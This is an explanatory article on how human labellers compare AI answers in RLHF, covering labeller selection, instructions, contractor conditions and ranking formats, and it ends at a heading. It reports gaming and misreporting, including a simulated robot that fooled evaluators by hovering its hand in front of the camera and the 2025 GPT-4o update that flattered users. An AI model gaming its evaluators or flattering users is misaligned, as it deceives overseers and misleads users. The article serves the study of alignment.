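# How human labellers rank AI answers and flag subtle errors in reinforcement learning from human feedback

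## Why models are trained on human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. For a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, those judgements are mostly comparisons. A person called a labeller reads two or more answers to the same request, or prompt, and marks which is better. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to build an automatic scoring system, then adjusts the model so that its answers score higher. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced the modern form of the method in 2017, testing it on simulated robots and video games. It became widely known five years later through ChatGPT.

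### Predicting text and answering a request

Training a language model starts with pretraining, in which the developer feeds it an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts the model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given.

Continuing text can resemble answering a question, up to a point. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the place of 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which went through RLHF and other further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

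A model trained only to predict text may continue a request instead of answering it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 returned three more requests for stories. This is a sensible prediction, since a web page with one writing exercise may well have others, but it is useless to someone who wants a story. Ouyang and colleagues call the training objective itself "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

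Developers still train models to imitate good answers, and this helps a good deal. But *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the imitation objective does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as picking the wrong synonym. It treats both as departures from the example text. Imitation also pushes the model towards every example in the set, including the poor ones.

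### The three stages

The standard recipe comes from InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues trained.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback begins with supervised fine-tuning. Labellers write example answers to a range of prompts, and the developer trains the base model to imitate those answers, so that it responds to a request instead of continuing the text. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this step.

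The fine-tuned model then generates several answers to the same prompt, and a labeller ranks them from best to worst. The developer uses these rankings to train a second model, called the reward model. For InstructGPT, the rankings covered about 33,000 prompts. The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model, altered to output a single number instead of text. Training raises the number for answers that labellers preferred and lowers it for the others, until the reward model can predict fairly well which of two new answers a labeller would pick.

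The last stage is reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and reward. The language model, now called the policy, writes answers to new prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm makes the policy more likely to produce the kinds of answer that scored well. A KL penalty lowers the reward when the policy drifts far from where it started, because the reward model is unreliable on text unlike its training data. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels at this stage. A developer can then collect comparisons of the improved model's answers and repeat the process.

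Developers use a reward model mainly to save human time. Reinforcement learning needs far more trials than people could judge, so the reward model scores the answers instead. The drawback is that the policy learns from labellers' judgements only indirectly, through the predictions of a model trained on their choices, including the mistaken ones.

Comparisons also carry information that example answers lack. Lambert notes that fine-tuning on examples trains the model token by token towards one particular text, while RLHF trains it on whole answers and indicates which of several is better. The worse answers therefore serve as negative examples for the model to move away from.

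### Why people compare

Some behaviour is easy to recognise but very hard to define. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Anyone can recognise a backflip from a short clip, but it is hard to write a formula that gives backflips a high score and everything else a low one. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an OpenAI post on the same work, includes a formula that the researchers took two hours to write, which combines rotation, height and the motion of the joints. The robot trained on it did flip, but less elegantly than the one trained on about 900 human comparisons, which took under an hour to collect. This is one example, and the researchers both supplied the comparisons and judged the elegance. A formula for a good summary or a tactful reply would be much harder to write,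 because both are more complex than a backflip.

Nobody could demonstrate the movement for the robot, since nobody has a body like that. People can write demonstrations for text, but writing is slow, and a model trained to imitate them is unlikely to become much better than they are. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) built a research programme on having people evaluate a model's outputs instead. They explicitly assume that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". If that is right, people can train a system to do things they could not do themselves.

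Everyday cases make the assumption plausible. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Engineers may need years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but any user can quickly see whether it works.

Labellers could score each answer instead of comparing answers, but Christiano and colleagues used comparisons because people found it much easier to be consistent with them than with absolute scores. They also used simulated feedback to test whether the choice mattered to the learning algorithm. Comparisons worked much better than scores on the robot tasks, but neither was consistently ahead on the Atari games, so human consistency is the stronger argument for comparisons.

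### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

In the 2017 experiments, contractors given one or two sentences of instruction watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. Each choice took three to five seconds. With 700 choices per task, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as ones trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the true reward. Seven Atari games needed 5,500 choices each, and the results were more mixed. On *Enduro*, a driving game, training on human feedback beat the standard algorithm used for comparison, apparently because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. On *Qbert*, the system failed to get past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that the short clips were confusing to judge.

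The team estimated that the computing for an Atari run cost about $25, and that 5,000 labels cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. People judged less than 1% of what the system did in training.

Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summarising Reddit posts, a task for which automatic measures were known to be poor. Labellers preferred the summaries from their model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained on comparisons, to the original poster's own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate. However, the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, and in a larger pair of models length explained about a third of the difference. The team also could not afford to spend the same amount on high-quality example summaries, so the experiment did not test how much of the gap better examples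 would have closed.

With InstructGPT, in 2022, OpenAI widened the task from summaries to whatever its customers typed in. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's by a wide margin. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that the company made it the default model in its service for developers that January. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, having trained it with the same methods apart from slight differences in how it collected the data.

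By 2026 RLHF had become one part of a longer process that developers call post-training. They now also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for tasks where a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics and coding. The check replaces the learned reward model. According to Lambert, RLHF mainly contributes to style and to subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, so developers still use human comparisons for much of the work where there is no correct answer to check against.

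### Where judging is the harder part

An early counterexample to the premise that judging is easier than doing came from the 2017 project itself. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand in front of the camera instead, where it seemed to have hold of the object without touching it. The people comparing clips rewarded this behaviour. OpenAI then added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. In its post about the project, OpenAI acknowledged that the method is only as good as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct.

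Text presents the same difficulty. Wei observes that fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. A model can avoid making up a reference to a journal article simply by leaving the reference out, but to catch a made-up one, a labeller has to suspect that it is false, search for the article and fail to find it. The usual argument for human comparison is that judging an answer is easier than writing one, but some faults are harder to spot than to avoid.

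Leike and colleagues allowed for exceptions, such as a bare yes or no, which may take as much work to check as answering the question from scratch. They replied that the user can also ask for an explanation, which is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. But in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of how people evaluate language models' answers, the evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, and a wrong explanation can score well on all three. The evaluators were a small, specialised group from a single institution, so the finding may not hold for labellers in general. Still, it suggests that a labeller under time pressure may judge whether an answer looks checked rather than whether it is correct.

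Stiennon and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a false statement in a summary was easy to catch because one only had to read the original. They expected more capable systems to make mistakes that were subtler and mattered more. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes fluent falsehoods as a central reliability risk that is hard to detect when the model sounds confident or the user does not know the field.

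### What "subtle misalignment" means

Subtle misalignment here means that a single answer departs from what the user or developer wants in a way that someone reading quickly is likely to miss.

The simplest kind of subtle error is a plausible false detail. For example, a user asks for a short biography of a chemist, and the answer gives the right university and discovery but the wrong year for the doctorate. Only someone who knows the date or looks it up will notice.

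An answer can also go wrong by accepting a false premise in the question. Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating. The answer offered several theories, attributed some of them to unnamed experts, and added that there was no hard scientific evidence for any. It never pointed out that people do not eat socks. The error is obvious here, but most readers would miss it if the question asked why a government had repealed an obscure law that is still in force and the answer gave a fluent account of the reasons.

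The third example is undeserved praise, such as when a model calls a weak business plan excellent. There may be no false fact to look up, and the user, who is best placed to complain, may not do so after being flattered. This happened at scale with an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the update as "overly flattering or agreeable". A second OpenAI post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the model had also been validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

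In AI safety, "misalignment" often refers more broadly to a system that pursues aims its developers did not intend. A fault in one answer may or may not reflect such aims. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes plausible falsehoods to ordinary statistical error, which persists because most tests give a better score for guessing than for admitting uncertainty. On that account, the chemist's wrong date can be explained without a motive. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the answer about socks also had an ordinary cause, since few of their training prompts contained a false premise. They did not measure honesty itself, because that would mean comparing what a model says with what it believes, and they had no way to infer its beliefs. A labeller, who sees only the text, cannot infer them either.

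## Who the labellers are and what they are told

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Ouyang and colleagues published the criteria for choosing the labellers, excerpts from their instructions and two surveys of the team.

### Choosing labellers for InstructGPT

Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and some were toxic, sexual, violent or political. OpenAI wanted labellers who would notice sensitive content and respond to it well, so it screened candidates in four ways. Researchers marked a set of prompts and answers for sensitive content and measured how often candidates marked the same items. They also ranked several answers themselves and compared their rankings with the candidates'. Candidates then wrote replies to prompts that needed tact, and researchers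 graded each reply from 1 to 7. Finally, researchers asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire people by demographic group, so it used these self-assessments to build a team that could recognise offence in many areas.

OpenAI loosely applied cutoffs for choosing labellers: 75% agreement with the researchers on both sensitive content and rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for written replies. The self-assessments had no right answers. The researchers made the final choice by judgement, using anonymised results.

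Two of these tests favoured people who already agreed with OpenAI's researchers. That helps keep labels consistent, but it also means the researchers' taste influenced who was selected. None of the tests directly measured whether a candidate could catch a plausible false statement, which is a different skill from noticing an offensive one.

OpenAI also hired a second group of labellers from the same suppliers without screening them, and used none of their work for training. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened labellers did, so the main result did not depend on the screening. But the gap between the two models was wide, so the test is weaker evidence about close calls, where a labeller's care and knowledge matter more.

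Nineteen labellers answered an anonymous survey. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the group did not represent everyone who would use the model. They add that the model also reflects the preferences of the researchers, who wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases.

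### Helpful, truthful and harmless

New labellers went through onboarding and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. OpenAI kept the team small partly to make this contact possible. The instructions changed during the project as the researchers rewrote confusing passages and worked out what they wanted to measure.

For the final evaluations, OpenAI asked labellers to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful answer follows the user's intention. This includes answering the question they meant to ask, even if they worded it badly, and not assuming that "football" means the American game. A truthful answer is accurate and does not mislead. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should say that she did not, rather than call the matter unclear. InstructGPT's answer about eating socks is not truthful by this definition. A harmless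 answer does not harm people physically, psychologically or socially, or damage property, the environment or the institutions that people depend on. OpenAI counted bad real-world advice as a harm.

When these aims conflicted, labellers were usually to prefer the more truthful and harmless answer to the more helpful one. They were to choose the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine, law, therapy or a loan application. If two answers were about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, labellers were to give the lower rank to the one more likely to hurt the user, or mark a tie if the task did not make clear which that was. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that labellers choose the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

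A labeller might have to choose between a long biography of a chemist that gives the wrong year for the doctorate and two correct sentences that leave out most of the chemist's career. The longer answer is much more helpful, and its error is small and has few consequences, so a labeller who follows the rule should prefer it even after noticing the mistake. If the wrong number were the dose of a medicine, the same rule would favour the shorter answer.

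While producing the training data, however, labellers put helpfulness above both truthfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues say they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but that putting them first in training would have raised difficult design questions, especially about when the model should refuse a request. Different applications carry different risks, and a model that learns to refuse may start refusing innocent requests. They left the problem to later work. The reward model therefore learned from rankings made under different priorities from those labellers used to judge the finished model.

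The instructions may also have affected the model in ways OpenAI did not intend. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there were too many factors to predict the outcome accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this came partly from telling labellers to reward "epistemic humility", a willingness to admit uncertainty. Labellers may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model would then have learned to score hedging more highly. The team did not test this by training on labels collected under different instructions.

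OpenAI at first asked labellers whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how someone would use the text. Labellers saw a prompt without knowing what product or situation it came from. OpenAI told them to skip very unclear tasks and, in general, tasks that needed expertise they lacked.

### Anthropic's choice of good conversationalists

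Anthropic, another AI developer, recruited workers differently. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a project in which workers talked with a model and chose between two answers at each turn. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and raised interesting subjects would also judge answers better, so they spot-checked the workers' writing and did not select people by how well their choices agreed with anyone else's.

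Many of the workers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Anthropic reviewed the 20 or so most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were the most varied and sophisticated. It hired others through Upwork after a similarly light check. The core group was about 30 people, who talked to the researchers daily on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

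Researchers more commonly check workers by carefully labelling a small set of examples, mixing them in with the ordinary work and seeing which workers give the same labels. This did not suit open-ended conversations, because workers who raised harder subjects faced harder choices between answers and often got lower agreement scores. A filter based on those scores could have removed some of the best workers. Without one, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor.

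Anthropic mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking. It was much firmer about made-up facts, telling workers that "lying isn't helpful", asking them to check specific claims and warning them that the model often invented websites and statistics. In one practice example, about a family introducing a new dog to their cat, a bad answer claimed that 70% of owners with several pets have trouble and recommended feeding the animals side by side. Anthropic explained that the statistic was made up and the advice was wrong.

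Bai and colleagues did not expect workers to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred answers containing broken web links. These must be among the easiest falsehoods to catch, since following a link takes a few seconds. Clear instructions were evidently not enough to make workers check.

### Project Lily

The workforce is now far larger. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media investigation published on 14 September, reports that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations. The article draws on leaked instruction guides, messages between workers, users' prompts and the rating system.

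A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and works through it in three steps:

1. Read a real user's prompt, which may include a whole conversation.
2. Summarise what the user seems to be asking ChatGPT to do.
3. Rate and critique a set of ChatGPT's answers.

InstructGPT's labellers also had to infer what a user wanted. Writing down their interpretation presumably helps others tell whether a strange rating comes from bad judgement or a misreading of the request.

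According to one guide, an excellent answer understands the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and is clear, natural and "appropriately warm". Contractors also train ChatGPT to reduce its sycophancy, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update in 2025. They also train it not to describe itself as though it were human. Anthropic warned its workers about this in 2022. In another of Anthropic's practice answers about the dog and the cat, the model claimed to have asked its son Cody, an expert on pets.

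Warmth and sycophancy can be hard to tell apart. If a user has written a weak business plan, a warm answer might recognise the work that went into it before explaining why the prices will not cover the costs. A sycophantic answer might open the same way but not mention the pricing problem. The contractor has to understand the plan to notice the omission.

Labellers who read real conversations can see users' personal information. The contractors do not see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's "memories", which covers what the person has used ChatGPT for and may include where they live. OpenAI told Cox that it first runs conversations through its Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information. It acknowledges that the filter can miss some details and remove too much elsewhere. Contractors have instructions to escalate tasks that contain personal information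 or raise safety concerns.

Some users whose prompts Cox saw had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation private. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 US users of ChatGPT and found that 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, above email and social media posts, but nearly half had discussed their health with a chatbot. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it, like OpenAI, uses human review to improve its models.

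### Contractors who use AI or choose the worse answer

Cox's *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (22 September 2026) cites an internal document that puts the number of contractors on some OpenAI projects at more than ten thousand. Some contractors have the job of reviewing others' work, including checking for undisclosed use of AI.

Reviewers may not use AI themselves, even to translate or correct grammar. They also may not use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. Instead, they look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of chatbots and work finished very quickly. They are supposed to judge the overall pattern and not tell the person they suspect their reasons, because that person could learn to hide AI use better. A careful person who writes like a chatbot could presumably fall under suspicion. Someone who used AI only to choose between two answers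 would leave no prose to examine.

Developers pay for human judgements to learn what people prefer. If a labeller secretly passes the question to a chatbot, the developer records a model's preference as a person's. This is different from AI help that the developer has designed and can measure.

Cox spoke to three contractors doing work for OpenAI, who all said they were not allowed to use AI. Two said people had lost their jobs for using it. One contractor, who admitted using AI, shared what they presented as a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the three worked for Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it removes people immediately once it confirms a violation.

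A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, said they either paid no attention and chose answers at random or deliberately chose the worst one to sabotage the training. Choosing at random between two answers mostly adds noise, because the labeller still picks the better one about half the time, while always choosing the worse answer makes the labels consistently wrong. Having a second labeller judge the same answers might expose either habit, but it costs money, and most InstructGPT comparisons had only one labeller.

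The workers' accounts, the internal rules and Mercor's statement together are fairly strong evidence that contractors use AI. How often they do it is much less clear. One contractor said that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, but that is an impression, and it leaves out anyone who wasn't caught. The evidence of sabotage is one anonymous contractor's account of their own behaviour. Cox does not say that this person worked on OpenAI's models, and the contractor was unsure whether the bad choices made much difference among hundreds of other people's ratings. The account is a good reason to check for deliberate mislabelling, but it can't be used to estimate how common that is.

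### Pay and time

The contractor with the termination letter said they had felt no joy in the work and had "needed a little boost". The InstructGPT labellers who answered OpenAI's survey were happier. Seventeen of the 19 agreed that their pay was fair, and all of them found the instructions clear. But fewer than half of the team responded, and they were answering questions from the company they worked for. Anthropic tried to pay its 2022 workers well above California's minimum wage and raised the rate for tasks that took longer.

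AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and about a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. Someone on the median wage and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would earn less than $12 for each hour at the computer.

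Some employers set an estimated time for each task. More than half of the workers given these estimates said the times were often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of all respondents said they were regularly given tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Labellers need knowledge to suspect a subtle error and time to check it.

The survey comes from organisations that campaign for better conditions, and workers with grievances may have been more willing to answer. It also covers data work in general, including rating search results, so the figures are not specific to RLHF labellers. Even so, the complaint about time fits what Bai and colleagues at Anthropic saw among their own workers. Those on Mechanical Turk, which pays by the task, produced comparisons much faster, but the team found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork, which can pay by the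 hour.

### Experts

One way to address labellers' lack of knowledge is to recruit experts. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a template for companies setting up a labelling project, assigns annotators topics in their own area of expertise. Each expert writes a prompt on the topic, receives several answers from the model and ranks them. The prompt should be open-ended, because the answer to a yes-or-no question reveals little about the model's knowledge or errors.

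Under the template, experts rank answers by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order, which is close to the order OpenAI used for InstructGPT's training data. Accuracy includes completeness, so an expert should mark down an answer that leaves out something relevant even if every sentence in it is true. Experts must also explain their rankings in detail and describe any trade-offs, such as preferring an accurate but slightly harmful answer to a safer one with mistakes.

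An expert who writes the prompt knows what they meant by it and probably knows what a good answer should contain. A general labeller reading a stranger's question about tax law or chemotherapy may know neither. A reviewer can also check the written reasons. But expertise is narrow, so a cardiologist may be no better than anyone else at judging a cover letter.

### When users do the comparing

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to the same question and asks which they prefer. The user costs the developer nothing extra, knows what they meant by the question and often knows the subject. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that this knowledge makes users the best judges of answers to their own prompts. But users have no particular reason to choose carefully, and many may click on either answer just to get back to what they were doing.

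A developer cannot easily test users as it would test contractors. It does not control what they ask, so it cannot insert questions whose best answers it already knows, and it cannot make them judge the same pair twice. Cai and Li propose taking the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model's answers more often than not, while users who click at random should choose each model about equally often. If both answers came from the same model, there would be no stronger model to favour, so a tally of choices could not separate attentive users from careless ones.

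They express this as a formula for the chance that a user picks the stronger model's answer:

chance = ½ + η × (μ − ½)

Here μ (mu) is how often a fully attentive person would pick the stronger model, and η (eta) is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 70%, a user with η = 0.5 picks the stronger model 60% of the time, and a user with η = 0, who clicks at random, picks it 50% of the time.

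The developer sees only the users' choices and has to infer attentiveness from them. Cai and Li do this with expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure. It starts with a rough picture of users as a whole, uses that to estimate how attentive each user probably is, improves the picture using those estimates, and repeats until the estimates stop changing much. The developer trains only on labels from users whose estimated attentiveness is above a chosen level. Cai and Li report that this filtering improved the models they trained.

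The choices alone do not show how attentive a user is, however. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive to two models of similar quality, or mostly inattentive to two of very different quality. In their main analysis, Cai and Li therefore assume that μ is known and the same for every user. They suggest estimating it by having engineers or language experts label a few dozen examples. With 50 examples and a true value of 70%, the estimate could easily be off by six or seven percentage points.

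The method also needs many choices from each user. Over ten choices, someone clicking at random has about a 17% chance of picking the stronger model at least seven times, which would make them look fully attentive in the example above. Saboteurs, who deliberately choose the worse answer, are easier to deal with. The formula does not allow for them, since attentiveness cannot fall below zero, but they would pick the stronger model less than half the time and should end up at the bottom of the scale with the random clickers.

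A harder problem is that the method measures attention by agreement with what people generally prefer. A careful user who likes the weaker model's shorter answers will look careless. If most people prefer a confident falsehood to an admission of uncertainty, those who choose the falsehood will look attentive, and the filter will keep their labels. OpenAI met a version of this problem when it added a simpler form of user feedback, ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, to the reward for its 2025 update to GPT-4o. It later wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

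## How answers are compared and what is recorded

A labeller may notice that an answer is friendly, a little too long and wrong about one date. If the screen offers only two buttons, the developer receives a single choice and none of those observations. The design of the task therefore limits what a model can learn from labellers.

### One task from start to finish

Ouyang and colleagues published screenshots of the page their labellers used for InstructGPT. The labeller first reads the prompt, here a request to summarise a news article, and works out what the user wants. Buttons at the top submit or skip the task, and a clock shows the total time spent.

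One of the model's answers appears beside the prompt. The labeller rates its overall quality from 1 (worst) to 7 (best), then answers a column of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer attempts the wrong task, would be inappropriate from a customer assistant, or gives harmful advice. The labeller repeats this for every answer to the prompt. OpenAI changed the questions during the project. Its published list includes one about made-up information, but that question does not appear in the screenshot.

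On the last page the answers appear together, and the labeller sorts them into columns from "Rank 1 (best)" to "Rank 5 (worst)". The screenshot shows several summaries of an article about parrots, some already ranked and two not yet ranked. OpenAI encouraged labellers to give answers of similar quality the same rank. Once every answer is ranked, the labeller submits the task.

The labeller has already read each answer closely enough to rate it, which presumably makes the ranking more careful. A labeller who only picked the better of two summaries could finish much sooner but would record much less information.

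### A clinic's opening hours

Suppose a prompt asks for a summary of a note about a clinic. The clinic opens at 9 on weekdays and 10 on Saturdays, and it is closed on Sundays. The model writes four answers:

- **A:** "The clinic opens at 9 on weekdays and 10 on Saturdays. It is closed on Sundays."
- **B:** "Good news! The clinic opens its doors at 9 every day except Sunday, and the team looks forward to seeing you."
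- **C:** "The clinic opens at 9 on weekdays and 10 on Saturdays."
- **D:** "Regular check-ups are a good way to look after your health."

A is correct. B is warmer, but anyone who relies on it on a Saturday will arrive an hour early. C is correct but leaves out Sunday, and D is off topic.

A careful labeller ranks them A, C, B, D. A hurried labeller, who likes B's tone and does not check its hours against the note, ranks them B, A, C, D. Each ranking contains six comparisons:

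| Comparison | Careful labeller prefers | Hurried labeller prefers | Flips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | Yes |
| A or C | A | A | No |
| A or D | A | A | No |
| B or C | C | B | Yes |
| B or D | B | B | No |
| C or D | C | C | No |

The labellers disagree on two comparisons, both involving B, because a labeller who missed one detail ranked B above two correct answers. They agree on the other four, but three of those involve D, which hardly anyone would mistake for a summary of the note. Their 67% agreement rate therefore comes mostly from the easiest judgements.

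A ranking also doesn't show the labeller's reasons. A labeller who put helpfulness first, as OpenAI asked for InstructGPT's training data, might have noticed the error in B and still ranked B above C because they thought a patient needs to know about Sunday. Someone who saw only the ranking could not tell whether the labeller had made that choice or missed the error.

### Choosing between two answers or ranking several

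In the simplest format, the labeller sees two answers and picks the better one. This format is easy to explain and each judgement is quick, but the labeller has to read two answers to produce one comparison.

Ranking several answers together yields more comparisons for the same amount of reading than judging them in pairs. A ranking of K answers contains K × (K − 1) ÷ 2 comparisons, so four answers give six and nine give 36. Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers between four and nine answers per prompt to speed up collection. To get the clinic's six comparisons one pair at a time, labellers would have to read 12 answers instead of four. For the 36 comparisons among nine answers, they would have to read 72 instead of nine. InstructGPT's 33,000 or so ranked prompts must have contained at least about 200,000 comparisons before OpenAI dropped the ties.

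However, the comparisons in a ranking are not independent evidence. The hurried labeller's one mistake about the clinic produced two wrong comparisons. Wrongly moving the worst of nine answers to the top would reverse eight comparisons. This dependence also affects how developers train a reward model on several comparisons from one ranking.

Comparing answers in separate pairs can reveal some careless work that ranking them would not. A labeller might prefer A to C, C to B and then B to A, and this contradiction would be a warning sign. A ranking cannot contain such a contradiction, because putting the answers in order makes every pair consistent, even if the labeller didn't think about each one.

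### Asking how much better

The careful labeller's ranking puts A above C and B above D, but it does not show which gap is larger. On a graded scale, the labeller also records how much better one answer is than the other. Lambert's chapter *Preference Data*, in the RLHF textbook, gives a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". A scale with an even number of points has no tie, so the labeller has to favour one answer.

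Anthropic used an eight-point scale in its 2022 project, but the reward model was trained only on which answer the worker preferred. Bai and colleagues dropped comparisons with the weakest available preference and weighted the rest equally. On a scale where 1 strongly favours A and 8 strongly favours B, that rules out 4 and 5. A 1 and a 3 both became "A is better", even though the worker who chose 3 may have had a mild preference and the one who chose 1 may have found B dangerous.

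Reducing the scale to a binary label makes the data simple to use, and leaving out the weakest preferences probably removes many near-guesses. But a preference can also be weak because the labeller barely noticed something important. A labeller who was unsure whether B gave the right Saturday hours might mark A as only slightly better, and the comparison would then be left out.

NVIDIA has published two sets of comparisons that record how strongly labellers preferred one answer to the other. For the earlier set, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, gave labellers six choices: either answer could be slightly better, better or much better. They did not allow ties because they wanted to discourage labellers from staying neutral and make them look harder for small differences. Some labellers still wrote in their explanations that the answers were equally good.

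Labellers could still reject both answers. In an example from the guidelines, a user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco, and the two answers are 8 pm and 10 pm. The correct time is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving, so labellers should mark neither answer as valid. If they had to choose one, the developer would get a preference between two wrong answers.

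The guidelines also define the steps. "Slightly better" is for differences of style or taste between answers that are equally correct and follow the instructions equally well. If everything else is tied, labellers should prefer the shorter answer. A correct answer is "much better" than an incorrect one, so the careful labeller should mark A as much better than B, even though B's error is a single hour on a single day. The hurried labeller, who sees only a difference in tone, should mark B as slightly better.

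Labellers do not always use these words in the same way. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reused the scale for a larger dataset. Scale AI managed the labellers for general, scientific and coding prompts, and their overall preferences clustered around "better" on either side. Another company, Translated, managed the labellers for prompts in languages other than English, and theirs clustered around the middle. The researchers suggest that Scale AI may have trained people to give firmer judgements, but the prompts also differed and may have been easier. A "better" from one workforce may therefore mean about the same as a "slightly better" from another.

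The strength of a preference can still be useful. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on the HelpSteer2 comparisons and used RewardBench, a test with 2,985 tasks, to measure how often each model scored the better of two answers higher. A model trained only on which answer won scored 91.5%, while one that gave more weight to stronger preferences scored 92.7%. Another way of using the same preference strengths gave no improvement, so the benefit depends on the training method.

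### One record

A developer could store the careful labeller's judgement of A and B like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Summarise this note: "The clinic opens at 9 on weekdays and 10 on Saturdays. It is closed on Sundays." |
| Chosen answer | "The clinic opens at 9 on weekdays and 10 on Saturdays. It is closed on Sundays." |
| Rejected answer | "Good news! The clinic opens its doors at 9 every day except Sunday, and the team looks forward to seeing you." |
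| Strength | 3 (much better) |
| Reason | The rejected answer gives the wrong opening time for Saturday. |
| Labeller ID | L-027 |

The hurried labeller's record would have the chosen and rejected answers swapped, with a strength of 1 and perhaps "friendlier" as the reason. A reviewer who saw both reasons could settle the disagreement by checking the note. If the developer had kept only the chosen and rejected answers, the reviewer would see only that the two records disagreed. The ID also lets a developer find the labeller's other work and check whether the same person often overlooks details.

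Even the fuller record applies to the whole answer, so it does not show that the mistake is in the words "9 every day". Labellers would have to flag parts of the text to record that.

The field name "chosen" can also be misleading. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative on the screen, not correct in any absolute sense. Both labellers preferred B to D, so both of their records would list B as the chosen answer, despite its wrong Saturday hours. The judgement is sound, and a model can still learn from it to stay on topic, but nothing in the record shows that the hours are wrong.

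### Scoring each answer alone

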